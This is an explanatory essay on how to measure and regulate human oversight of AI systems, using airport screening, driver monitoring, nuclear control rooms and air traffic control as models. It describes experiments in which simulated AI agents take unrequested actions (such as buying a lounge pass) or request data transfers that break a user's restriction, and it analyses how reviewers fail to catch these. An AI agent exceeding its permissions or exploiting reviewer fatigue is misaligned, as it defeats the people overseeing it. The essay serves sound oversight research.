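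More seriously, the airport's TIP records contained only hits and misses. If a screener stops a bag with no fictional threat in it, her colleagues search it, but the TIP score doesn't count a false alarm. Buser and colleagues note that systems that show complete images of bags that aren't physically there can also show harmless bags, which would make it possible to measure false alarms.

A 2015 European Commission regulation also normally limits screeners to 20 minutes of viewing images at a time, followed by at least 10 minutes away from them. The limit applies only when images arrive without interruption. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, a thesis, notes that little is known about how performance changes over time during screening. The study of baggage screeners mentioned earlier found no disadvantage in sessions of up to an hour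 when screeners chose their own breaks. The limit is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't mark a measured point at which performance starts to fail.

Screeners also take a separate test to keep their certification. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025), whose certification rules have applied since January 2026, requires this test to contain images of varying difficulty and cover every category of prohibited item relevant to the job. A training institute that runs the certification for the authorities must be independent of the companies that employ the screeners. Screeners who don't recertify within a reasonable time, normally three months at most, lose their authorisation to screen.

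### Driving

A car can't easily test its driver by planting a hazard on a public road, so EU rules focus on the driver's condition. The EU's 2019 vehicle safety regulation requires new cars to warn drowsy drivers, and a later phase added a warning for distracted drivers.

The detailed rules for drowsiness systems, adopted in 2021 as Delegated Regulation 2021/1341, let manufacturers choose how to detect drowsiness. Many infer it from steering. The manufacturer has to test the system on human drivers and compare its warnings with their ratings on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, the single question with nine answers. The system must warn drivers who reach level 8, at which they are sleepy and need some effort to stay awake, and it must detect more than 40% of these cases on average. This figure, called "sensitivity" in the regulation, is a hit rate, not the d′ of signal detection theory.

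A system could therefore meet the standard while missing more than half of the sleepy drivers. That may be good enough for a safety aid, since drivers would otherwise get no warnings at all, and they might start to ignore a system that warned too readily. But the absence of a warning is then only weak evidence that a driver is alert. Suppose drivers are dangerously sleepy 5% of the time, and a system detects 40% of these cases and gives false alarms 2% of the time. When the system gives no warning, the chance that the driver is sleepy falls only from 5% to 3.1%. An employer who used a similar detector on the hiring manager would learn little about the manager's alertness from an afternoon without warnings.

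Another limitation is that the validation compares the detector with drivers' ratings of their own sleepiness rather than with their mistakes on the road, so it tests one proxy for safety against another.

Distraction systems track the driver's gaze. Under rules adopted in 2023, they warn a driver who looks down for too long, for example at a phone in her lap. The limit is about 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h and 6 seconds at lower speeds.

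Both systems usually do no more than warn the driver. The 2019 regulation requires them to process data within the car, delete it immediately afterwards and keep it from third parties. A driver's employer therefore can't use the warnings to discipline her, whereas an airport can look up a screener's results for the past year. These rules protect drivers' privacy, but they also mean that nobody can use the data to find out whether the warnings prevent crashes.

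Even a perfect measure of where drivers look wouldn't show whether they are ready to take over. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars reported experiments in which people supervised a highly reliable self-driving system on a test track. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the system did not react. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

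Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had seen the obstacle but hadn't understood that they needed to act. Some may have expected the car to steer around it because the car had handled everything else. The sample was small, so the true crash rate could plausibly be from 19% to 39%, but even 19% is far too high for a gaze or hands-on-wheel check to prove that a driver is ready to act. Similarly, an eye tracker could show that the hiring manager read every answer behind a red score, but not that she was prepared to overrule the score.

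### Nuclear control rooms

Nuclear regulators can use simulators to test how control room crews respond to dangerous failures, whereas tracking drivers' gaze doesn't show how drivers would respond. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews control room designs using a guide called NUREG-0711, whose third revision dates from 2012. The guide is written for the commission's staff and is not a regulation, so a company may propose another method if it can justify it.

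One step in the guide is "integrated system validation", which tests the screens, alarms, procedures and crew together. Plant operators work through normal conditions, failed instruments and accidents in a realistic simulator. Testers record several kinds of measure:

- How the plant performed, such as whether temperatures and water levels stayed within limits.
- Whether the crew completed the necessary tasks correctly and in time.
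- How well the crew understood what was happening.
- How heavy their workload was.
- Physical factors, such as whether they could reach the controls and read the displays.

The company has to specify which measures decide whether the design passes, and what counts as a pass. It uses the other measures to explain why crews performed as they did. Plant and task performance are the natural pass-or-fail measures, while workload and awareness mainly help explain the results.

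Suppose a pipe starts leaking and the plant's safety analysis allows the crew 30 minutes to isolate it. If a crew takes 35 minutes, the design fails that scenario even if the crew reports a comfortable workload, and the company must resolve the problem before the design can pass. If another crew isolates the leak in 12 minutes but reports an extremely heavy workload, the design passes, but its developers should find out why the workload was so heavy. They may find that 40 alarms sounded at once and that a less experienced crew would have missed the important one.

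With this division, nobody has to choose a maximum safe workload score, and a crew's comfortable ratings can't make up for a late response. The scores are used instead to help explain poor performance, which they can do reasonably well. If a planted-error test has shown that the hiring manager misses many errors, her workload ratings may help her employer find out why.

A plant has only a small number of crews to test, so even a perfect record in simulator validation leaves uncertainty about the design. Crews in a simulator also know that something will probably go wrong, whereas a crew running the plant may go years without an accident. The validation is therefore better evidence that an alert crew can cope with a failure than that a bored crew will notice one on a night shift.

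Validation covers only the design. The operators who later use it need their own licences, and US rules require them to pass an operating test every year.

### Air traffic control

Air traffic services try to prevent overload and fatigue before a shift begins. Planners estimate how much work a given amount of traffic will create in each sector, the block of airspace that a team controls. In one method, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, treats a sector as overloaded if its tasks would occupy a controller for more than 70% of an hour. Managers can then restrict traffic or split the sector between two teams. In simulations, controllers often rate their own workload every few minutes on a five-point scale, which helps planners compare sector layouts and new tools.

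The main tool for managing fatigue is the roster. EU Regulation 2017/373 requires air traffic control providers to limit hours per duty period, time spent controlling traffic without a break, and consecutive night duties. They must also set minimum rest periods and consult the controllers. Providers choose the figures, much as the AI Act leaves caseloads to deployers. But the regulation requires providers to write down how long someone can work without a break, while the AI Act doesn't require this of employers.

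Aich and colleagues think scheduling deals with fatigue more effectively than monitoring does. They see vigilance as the best candidate for real-time monitoring, but report that air traffic services have not systematically built such monitoring into their safety systems.

*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) tested a system that responds to low vigilance in air traffic controllers. Fourteen professional controllers each supervised two 45-minute simulations of traffic around Munich while researchers recorded their brain activity with EEG. In one simulation, the automation stayed at its highest level and handled nearly everything. In the other, a computer checked an EEG vigilance index every five minutes. If the index had been mostly low, the computer gave the controller more to do, such as accepting aircraft by hand and answering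 questions about the traffic. When the index recovered, the automation took over again.

The vigilance index, which ran from 0 (low) to 1 (high), averaged 0.42 with constant automation and 0.51 with adaptive automation, a statistically significant difference. The share of time classified as low vigilance fell from 60% to 39%.

Nobody knows whether the controllers performed better. The paper's abstract says performance measures confirmed the results, but its discussion section says the researchers couldn't measure performance because the automation, at its highest level, left the controllers nothing to do. The controllers' average workload rating rose from 38 to 43 when the automation adapted, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

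The higher index may not reflect greater vigilance. Di Flumeri and colleagues calibrated it the same way as the controllers' EEG index described earlier, treating a period with questions about the traffic as high vigilance and a later period without them as low. The adaptive system asked similar questions when it reduced the automation, so the index could have risen partly because controllers were answering questions again, whether or not they would have noticed a conflict between aircraft any sooner.

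The eye-tracking results give the idea some support. Controllers looked at newly arrived aircraft slightly sooner when the automation adapted. They also shifted their gaze a little less often, which the researchers interpreted as more careful looking. But the researchers acknowledged that frequent shifts could instead indicate more active monitoring, so they could have read either an increase or a decrease as favouring the system.

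The experiment also couldn't show that the EEG was necessary because, as Di Flumeri and colleagues point out, it had no comparison in which the automation changed at random times. If controllers benefited just from having more to do, a timer might have worked as well as the 15-electrode EEG. Four of the ten researchers worked for BrainSigns, a company in this field, which is another reason to want an independent test. Aich and colleagues class the study as a proof of concept.

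A better experiment would make the automation miss a few conflicts and count how many the controllers caught with constant, random and EEG-controlled automation. An employer could run a similar test by sometimes hiding the hiring tool's scores and asking the manager to judge applicants herself. This might make her work less dull, but the employer would still need to plant errors in the scores to learn whether she caught more of the tool's mistakes when the scores came back.

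### What carries over to AI oversight

TIP is the closest model for the hiring manager, because it measures each person's catch rate during real work and researchers have compared its results with tests that use real prohibited items. But the X-ray machines in Buser and colleagues' study had no automated explosive detection, so the screeners had no machine verdict to agree with, whereas the hiring manager sees the tool's score. The study therefore provides no evidence about automation bias. To test for that, her employer has to plant errors in the scores, because difficult applications without scores would test only her judgement of applicants.

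Airports also have a good idea of what they are looking for. The airport in the study used two libraries, each with about 1,000 images showing roughly 250 items from four angles. It replaced at least 10% of the images every year. AI errors can change much faster. A developer may update a hiring tool several times a year, and any update could introduce a kind of mistake that the old planted errors don't cover. The problem is worse for an agent that writes code and runs commands, because it can go wrong in so many ways. The employer would need to look for new kinds of error after each update and add them to the test.

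AI oversight also differs from these fields in what happens after a bad test result. Screeners, nuclear operators and air traffic controllers have to qualify for their jobs and can lose the right to do them. The AI Act requires overseers to be competent but sets no examination. If the hiring manager catches 60% of planted errors, her employer has no professional standard for deciding whether she should continue, retrain or stop. She may also have been hired to run a department, with checking the tool's scores as one task among many.

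Simulation should be easier for AI systems than for nuclear reactors. A nuclear simulator has to imitate the reactor, but an employer can often run a copy of the actual hiring tool on old or invented applications, much as Anthropic's trial used a test environment. Simulators are the right place to test how monitors handle rare, serious failures, but they can't easily reproduce months of uneventful work. Planting errors in the normal queue is a better way to test monitors under those conditions. Airports test screeners both ways, with a standardised image test for certification and fictional threats during ordinary shifts.

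## Should these measures be used to compare oversight designs?

If planted errors show that managers miss too many of the hiring tool's mistakes, their employer has to change some part of the oversight design, which includes the dashboard, the caseload, the shifts, the training, the managers' authority and the rule for which cases reach a person. Each part has several plausible versions. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, suggest letting an AI agent finish a whole unit of work so that the overseer can review related actions together. That might help her see how the actions fit together, or it might give her a long list to skim. Workload and vigilance scores can help an employer understand such differences, but it shouldn't use them to choose between designs.

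### What the scores can add

The scores take little time and effort to collect. A designer with six rough versions of a dashboard could collect workload ratings for all of them in a week and fix the ones that leave people no time to read.

Workload measures can also help explain why a design fails. If users of two dashboards both catch only 60% of errors by the end of the day, one group may be short of time and the other bored. The catch rates won't show this difference, but the separate workload ratings might. Nuclear regulators already use workload scores this way when they review control rooms.

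A third reason is that a test may last two weeks while people use the design for years. The users in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* who switched to automatic approval had presumably found the prompts tiring, so workload ratings might have given some warning, but the users' reports don't include any. A high workload rating is therefore weak evidence that the design will fail, but it is a good reason to repeat the planted-error test a few months later.

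Workload may also be the wrong thing to ask about. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, October 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. As part of their job, the tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students, and gave feedback on how the assistant should behave. The researchers used questionnaires, workshops and weekly meetings to learn whether the tutors found the work stimulating and its demands tolerable, and how competent, free and connected to other people they felt. They also measured the interface's usability, but not how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught.

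The tutors mostly found the workload manageable. They complained more about repetition and about not knowing whether their feedback changed anything, and one called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". A low workload score could easily have hidden these complaints. Eight tutors on one course can't show how common such complaints are, but an employer that wants early warning of disengagement should also ask its overseers whether they think their interventions matter.

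### When a comfortable design catches less

In the ninth week, the researchers gave the tutors a new interface with a filter that let them choose which conversations to review. The tutors liked it because they could concentrate on the most stimulating conversations. The filter may keep people engaged, but they would never see the errors in the dull conversations.

Earlier workshops suggest a similar risk. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked experts in computer science and psychology to spend 20 minutes checking an AI system's grading of student tests. Many checked the tests one by one and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about approaches such as checking borderline cases or focusing on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. A questionnaire about how the work felt might have favoured both approaches.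 Checking borderline cases is a sensible way to look for errors, but there is no reason to expect errors mainly in the tests that are enjoyable to grade.

People can also become faster and more confident without becoming much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new interface for checking the work of an AI agent that browses the web. The interface showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

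A larger experiment found a difference in protection that did not show up in ratings. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated AI assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action, and a second decided only on actions an AI model flagged. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

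| Design | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Approve flagged actions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The standing rules cut the number of requests by about 40% but gave the weakest protection. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. Their ratings of effort and control did not differ reliably from those of the other groups, so an employer who relied on the ratings would not have noticed the weaker protection.

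Some approvals in this experiment were reasonable. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, for example, and some may have been glad of the offer. But when the assistant asked, people with standing rules approved each of the seven actions more often than the other groups did. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference in blocking between standing rules and approving every action remained statistically reliable, but the difference between standing rules and flagged actions did not. Nobody had real money or data at stake, so the percentages may not apply to people's own accounts.

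### The approval-request experiment

A November 2026 experiment gives a clearer reason not to choose the design with the lowest workload. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways for an AI agent to ask for approval. In one scenario, the user has said the agent may send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asks to send the auditor a file containing individual invoice rows. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only if she knows where the file's contents came from.

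The participants were 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces. Each judged six unsafe and six legitimate requests, for a total of 960 decisions. The basic prompt briefly described the action. The second interface added the action's exact details, and the third also showed the user's original restriction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, a "ledger", contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant ones into a statement of what the action would do.

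| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median decision time | NASA-TLX (raw) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

An employer who chose by workload or speed would have picked the basic prompt, although its users approved more than twice as many unsafe requests as the ledger's users. The basic prompt was easy partly because it left out information reviewers needed. The log and the ledger had almost equal workload scores, so an employer couldn't have used workload to choose between them.

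Reviewers who used the ledger were more inclined to refuse in general, which explains part of their better catch rate. But they were also better at telling the two kinds of request apart. The sensitivity measure d′, calculated from the pooled rates, rises from 1.26 with the basic prompt to 1.77 with the ledger, while the response criterion c falls from 0.75 to 0.19.

The extra refusals would matter more at work, where most requests are legitimate. If 1 request in 100 were unsafe and these rates stayed the same, then of every 10,000 requests, reviewers with the ledger would stop about 31 more unsafe ones than reviewers with the basic prompt and wrongly refuse about 580 more legitimate ones. That trade could be worth making for bank transfers but not for calendar invitations.

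The ledger's advantage over the log is uncertain. After adjustment, ledger users' approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and half of the requests were unsafe. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether users would still read the ledger carefully after hundreds of requests in a day, nearly all of them harmless.

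### How to run a fair comparison

An employer comparing oversight designs for its hiring managers should first name the harms oversight is meant to prevent, such as rejecting a strong applicant or treating similar applicants differently. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording the goals of oversight, its risks, the people responsible and the organisation around them. When they tried it on a hiring system, they found that two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. An employer would want to settle who is responsible for what before testing a new dashboard.

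The employer also has to decide what counts as an error. The tutors in Faas and colleagues' study gave the assistant contradictory feedback because nobody had decided how it should behave. The employer should set that definition, the lowest acceptable catch rate and the highest acceptable false alarm rate before it sees any results.

The planted errors should resemble the tool's real mistakes in kind, difficulty and frequency. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short programs with an AI coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants resolved the hardest of these defects in 8% of cases and the easiest in 75%. A tester who planted only the hardest defect would have drawn very different conclusions about the same people and interface than one who planted only the easiest. The errors should also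 be equally difficult in both designs, because otherwise the design with the easier errors will probably look better.

The test should use the managers who will do the job, and have them review their usual 400 applications over a full eight-hour shift, with the usual phone calls. A short session with volunteers can show that a screen is confusing, but not how well a manager uses it late in a shift.

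The employer should then assign the designs at random. It could give each design to half of the managers, or have every manager use both for two weeks in a random order. The second method compares each manager with herself, so differences in skill matter less. The order has to vary because if every manager used the new dashboard second, it could look better only because they had practised. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study resolved 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. Learning can also hide fatigue within a shift, so managers should practise with each design before the employer starts counting.

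Testers should measure the catch rate and the false alarm rate near the start, in the middle and near the end of the shift. Suppose the true catch rates near the end are 60% with one design and 75% with the other. Testers would need about 150 planted errors per design to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 15 managers used each design and each saw one planted error in the last two hours of every shift, the test would take ten working days. Differences between managers would increase the number of planted errors needed.

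A design can also reduce harm by reducing the number of problems people face. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them. An employer that measured only the catch rate would give a design no credit for keeping errors from reaching a manager, so it should also count the wrong results that remain at the end.

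The same test should include workload ratings. Managers should fill in the same version of the NASA-TLX at the same points in the shift, before anyone tells them how many errors they missed, and the employer should keep the six separate ratings as well as the total. The employer might also ask how thoroughly they checked. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the 16 participants who caught one hidden defect and missed another rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the defect they caught. But people who gave themselves higher ratings did not generally check more, so the question is useful only for comparing ratings from the same person.

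Confidence was less informative, since participants rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where a defect remained. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not reliably distinguish success from failure either. Participants' physical arousal declined gradually over the session, even though they resolved more defects in the second round. An employer who treated lower arousal as a sign of worse oversight would have wrongly concluded that oversight was getting worse.

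### Choosing between two designs

Suppose the test produces these invented results:

| Design | Catch rate in first hour | Catch rate in eighth hour | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 60% | 70 |
| B | 78% | 75% | 45 |

Neither design is better at every hour, so the choice depends on how long the managers work. If the catch rates fall steadily, managers lose about 3.6 percentage points an hour with design A and 0.4 with design B. Averaging over the hours gives:

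| Shift length | Average with A | Average with B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 83.2% | 77.8% |
| 4 hours | 79.6% | 77.4% |
| 6 hours | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| 8 hours | 72.5% | 76.5% |

Design A is better for shifts of up to five hours and B for shifts of six hours or more. This assumes that the decline is steady, but in laboratory vigilance tasks most of it typically comes early. If the catch rate with A dropped to 60% by the second hour, it would average 72.5% over a two-hour shift, and B would be better even for a shift that short. The employer therefore needs a measurement in the middle of the shift.

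Breaks could change the answer again. If a proper break after four hours brought managers using A back to 85%, they would average 79.6% over the whole day, more than B. A break would help less if habituation were the cause, so the employer should test A with and without one.

The workload scores do not change any of these averages. If the employer had only those scores, it would probably choose B, which is the better design for an eight-hour shift but not for a four-hour one. Once the employer has the catch rates, A's score of 70 may help explain why performance with A falls. If the score comes mostly from time pressure, the employer could keep A and cut the caseload. It might also retest A after a few months, even on short shifts, in case managers have started taking shortcuts. If the two designs had equal catch and false alarm rates, the employer should choose B, because A would make the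 managers' work harder without any benefit.

Counting false alarms could reverse the choice between A and B. Suppose managers start the day with a false alarm rate of 5% under both designs, and it stays there with B but falls steadily to 0.8% with A. Managers using A are then about as good at telling right scores from wrong ones at the end of the day as at the start, but more reluctant to reject any. If the tool gets 1% of its scores wrong, a manager using B for an eight-hour day would catch 0.16 more errors than with A and raise about eight more false alarms, or roughly 50 false alarms for each extra error caught. Rechecking those 50 at ten minutes each would take more than eight hours. Many employers should accept that extra work to save a strong applicant from rejection, but they can't weigh it if they measure only the catch rate.

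### Is the person helping at all?

The better of two oversight designs may still be worse than no oversight. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than whichever of them did better alone.

As the planted-error example showed, a manager whose rejections are final can leave more wrong results than the tool alone would. She reduces their number only if:

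false alarm rate < catch rate × error rate ÷ (1 − error rate)

For B on an eight-hour shift, the catch rate is 76.5%. If the tool gets 1% of its scores wrong and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the manager improves the results only if her false alarm rate is below 0.77%. At a false alarm rate of 5%, she makes them worse. If leaving a wrong score in place does ten times as much harm as changing a right one, the limit rises to 7.7%, and her oversight is worthwhile at 5%.

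Yan's experiment allows a rough comparison with an AI acting alone. The model that screened actions for the second group flagged all seven unrequested actions and 3 of the 11 actions that the task required. If it had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped every unrequested action but completed only 73% of the required ones. When people decided whether to allow the flagged actions, they blocked 54% of the unrequested actions and completed 97% of the required ones. If the unrequested actions could do serious harm, blocking everything the model flagged might be better. However, the model judged only 18 scripted actions, so its success in flagging all the unrequested ones is weak evidence of how it would do on others.

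Measuring the person alone takes more work, because the employer has to hide the tool's scores for a random sample of applicants whose correct scores it knows, and ask the managers to judge them unaided. This can reveal whether the tool is making the managers' judgments worse. In the mammography pilot, the AI tool seemed to have this effect on readers when it missed a cancer. An employer that only compared two AI dashboards would not notice a loss that both had caused.

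### How many cases should a person review?

An oversight design also determines how many cases people review, and the right number is hard to guess from the AI's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

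Having people review more cases may not make a system safer if they get worse at reviewing as the number of cases grows. According to Reid and colleagues, one way systems of AI agents can fail is that oversight saturates faster than people can intervene. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models the problem for an AI agent that runs commands and edits files. An automated guard gives each proposed action a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a person for approval.

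The person is perfectly reliable for the first C reviews, where C is her capacity. After that, her chance of stopping a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 50 is 80% reliable at her 60th review, 50% at her 75th, and 20% from her 90th onwards. Dangerous actions can therefore get through if the threshold is too high, because the guard lets them run without review, or if it is too low, because the reviewer uses up her capacity on harmless actions and approves dangerous ones later.

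Turan ran the model on 125 actions, 83 of which counted as dangerous, to find what share of actions to send to the person so that the fewest dangerous ones got through.

| Capacity C | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 50, sending 72% of actions to the person let through about 18 of the 83 dangerous ones, while sending all of them let through about 32. In this model, more human review makes the system less safe beyond a certain point.

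These figures come from a simulation that assumes fatigue, as Turan makes clear, and nobody fitted the formula to real reviewers. If the reviewer's reliability never fell, reviewing everything would let through the fewest dangerous actions, so the result depends entirely on the assumed decline. That decline is very steep, at 2 points per review. With design A in the example above, the catch rate falls by only 0.07 points per application (25 points over about 350 applications), and the breast-screening specialists described earlier showed no significant decline over as many as 200 women. The simulation probably also overstates how reliable fresh reviewers are, since testers in Anthropic's trial blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

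Turan builds on an earlier model, *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), whose evaluation also relies on simulated human performance. Field data can't yet replace these simulations. In *Habituation at the Gate*, code reviewers' approval rate rose with experience, but they also took longer over their reviews, perhaps because their backlogs had grown. The study didn't record which code was wrong, so it can't show where the reviewers' capacity ran out.

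An employer can replace the assumed curve with catch rates from its own planted-error test. Suppose it is considering having managers review only the 200 applications that the tool marks as most doubtful, which would take four hours instead of eight. They would miss every error in the other 200. With design A, they would catch 79.6% of the errors in the applications they reviewed over four hours, compared with 72.5% over a full day. Reviewing only the doubtful half would catch more errors than reviewing all 400 applications if that half contained more than about 91% of the errors. With B, the catch rate hardly falls during the day, so the doubtful half would have to contain about 99%. To estimate the actual share, the employer would have to recheck a random sample from both halves.

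## Should regulators accept or require these measurements?

When Article 14 takes effect for hiring tools in December 2027, inspectors will need a way to judge whether the manager's oversight is effective. In their paper on compliance testing, Langer and colleagues expect the methods to fall somewhere between checking off a list of safeguards and testing whether overseers catch the system's errors.

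### Checklists and tests

A checklist might require that the overseer has been told people tend to overtrust AI, has been trained in what the system can and can't do, and has a stop button. An auditor could probably confirm all of this in an afternoon. But the hiring manager who only glances at red scores could pass every item. A longer list could add required skills or a maximum shift length, but Langer and colleagues point out that there is no obvious place to stop adding items. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check.

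*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, November 2026) presents a toolkit, developed with an Italian bank, that turns seven articles and one annex of the AI Act into 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions for providers of hiring tools. One of the questions on Article 14 is about the information and tools that help overseers interpret the system's outputs. A provider could submit the output of a tool that explains scores as evidence. That would show that an explanation exists, but not that a recruiter who reads it notices when a score is wrong.

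Other questions in the toolkit call for tests of the AI system. For example, a provider might remove parts of a CV and measure how the score changes. A question about recruiters would suit the same format, such as what share of planted errors they caught and how many correct scores they rejected. A checklist can therefore require a test, and its value depends on the evidence that an auditor accepts.

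In the empirical approach, overseers monitor a system for a set time while testers record whether they detect its errors, intervene when necessary and override the outputs they should. Langer and colleagues warn that such testing requires people trained in psychology or user research. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and a software update or staff change may make them outdated.

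The difference in workload may be smaller than it sounds. The recruitment toolkit has nearly 70 questions per article on average, so at 15 minutes each, one article would take about 17 hours. If each planted error took an hour to prepare, 59 of them would take about 60 hours, including the manager's review time. That is three or four times as much work, not counting expert help or checking some error-free cases, but it is manageable for an employer whose managers each review 400 applications a day.

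Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by testing overseers when the checklist gives an unclear result. But oversight that is only nominal can clearly pass the checklist. If the employer has trained the manager and given her a working override button, the checklist gives no reason to test her. Better reasons to test would be the harm a missed error could cause and warning signs in the logs, such as an override rate of zero or review times too short for anyone to have read the files.

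### What official bodies recommend

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, already lists some of these measures in its audit toolkit. In *Human review*, the ICO expects organisations to give reviewers enough time and a manageable caseload, though it gives no figure for the caseload. It also expects them to log each override of an AI decision and why it was made, and to document target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerances when they use human review to test an AI system.

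The toolkit treats testing the reviewers as optional. It lists mystery shopping among its "options to consider", describing the use of deliberately misleading information to ensure that a reviewer's input is meaningful. The toolkit doesn't make clear when the reviewer would receive this information, but the idea resembles a planted error. An employer could follow all the main recommendations without finding out how many errors its reviewers miss.

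The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, describes a planted-error test in more detail. It suggests that providers build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately generates some wrong outputs. In one example, a system proposes an unsuitable dose of insulin, and the doctor has to notice the mistake and enter the correct dose. The deployer would use this mode before introducing the system and when training staff. The guideline isn't legally binding and sets no pass mark.

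AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because in live use they could lead to real mistakes. That rule makes sense for an insulin pump. But a test before launch can't detect the carelessness that may develop after months of correct outputs, and a doctor in a test environment may know that no patient is at risk. For a hiring tool, the employer could safely add an invented applicant to the live queue. A better rule would allow live tests whenever the tester can reliably stop a forced error from affecting anyone.

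The European Data Protection Supervisor goes further and recommends regular external audits that examine the people as well as the technology, including how far they depend on the system's outputs. It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. To judge whether officers relied on the system too much, an auditor would have to know which recommendations were wrong, because perfect overseers would also agree with it in 95% of cases if it were wrong 5% of the time.

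EDPS also suggests adding simulated anomalies to ordinary work to keep people alert, and gives the fictional threats in airport X-rays as an example. It calls for standard metrics of how well human oversight performs. It also recommends, drawing on the legal scholar Johann Laux, that organisations publish the results of empirical tests of their oversight. That would help applicants and regulators, who otherwise have no way to learn an employer's catch rate. But EDPS says it offers no legal interpretation, so these recommendations create no new duty for employers.

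### What the standards will require

Langer and colleagues argue that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always find a justification afterwards. The EU plans to fill this gap with harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these translate legal requirements into technical specifications and help providers demonstrate compliance.

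CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards organisations, have drafted a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, which DIN, the German standards body, published in English in August 2026. In December 2025, AESIA still listed human oversight as part of a broader draft that also covered logging and transparency. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses on reaction time, "overload and conflict" and "testing for automation bias".

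The clause on testing could be an important addition, since Article 14 mentions only awareness of automation bias. But the clause's title doesn't specify who must run the test or whether overseers must reach a minimum catch rate. The clause is less than a page long, which leaves little room for a detailed method.

DIN says the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A provider can test its dashboard on a sample of recruiters, but it doesn't decide how many applications the hiring manager reviews in a day. The provider could still include a planted-error test in its instructions for use. Employers would then have a legal reason to run the test, because Article 26 requires them to use the system according to those instructions.

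The public consultation on the draft closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN's catalogue. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets an AI standard skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. The committee then deals with any comments in the next version. If the oversight standard takes this route, a weak testing clause could remain in force until that version appears, even if critics object to it.

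An international standard is also in preparation. The draft, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026. ISO/IEC describes it as guidance on how people control and monitor AI systems. Guidance can recommend a performance test but can't require one, so regulators who want a compulsory test will have to look to the European standard or write one themselves.

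### Who should have to prove that oversight works?

Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a provider cannot comply just by warning overseers about automation bias. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so they say someone has to assess whether the warning works. They also want deployers to share the responsibility, because providers control the design of the screen but deployers control the workload and much else that contributes to the bias.

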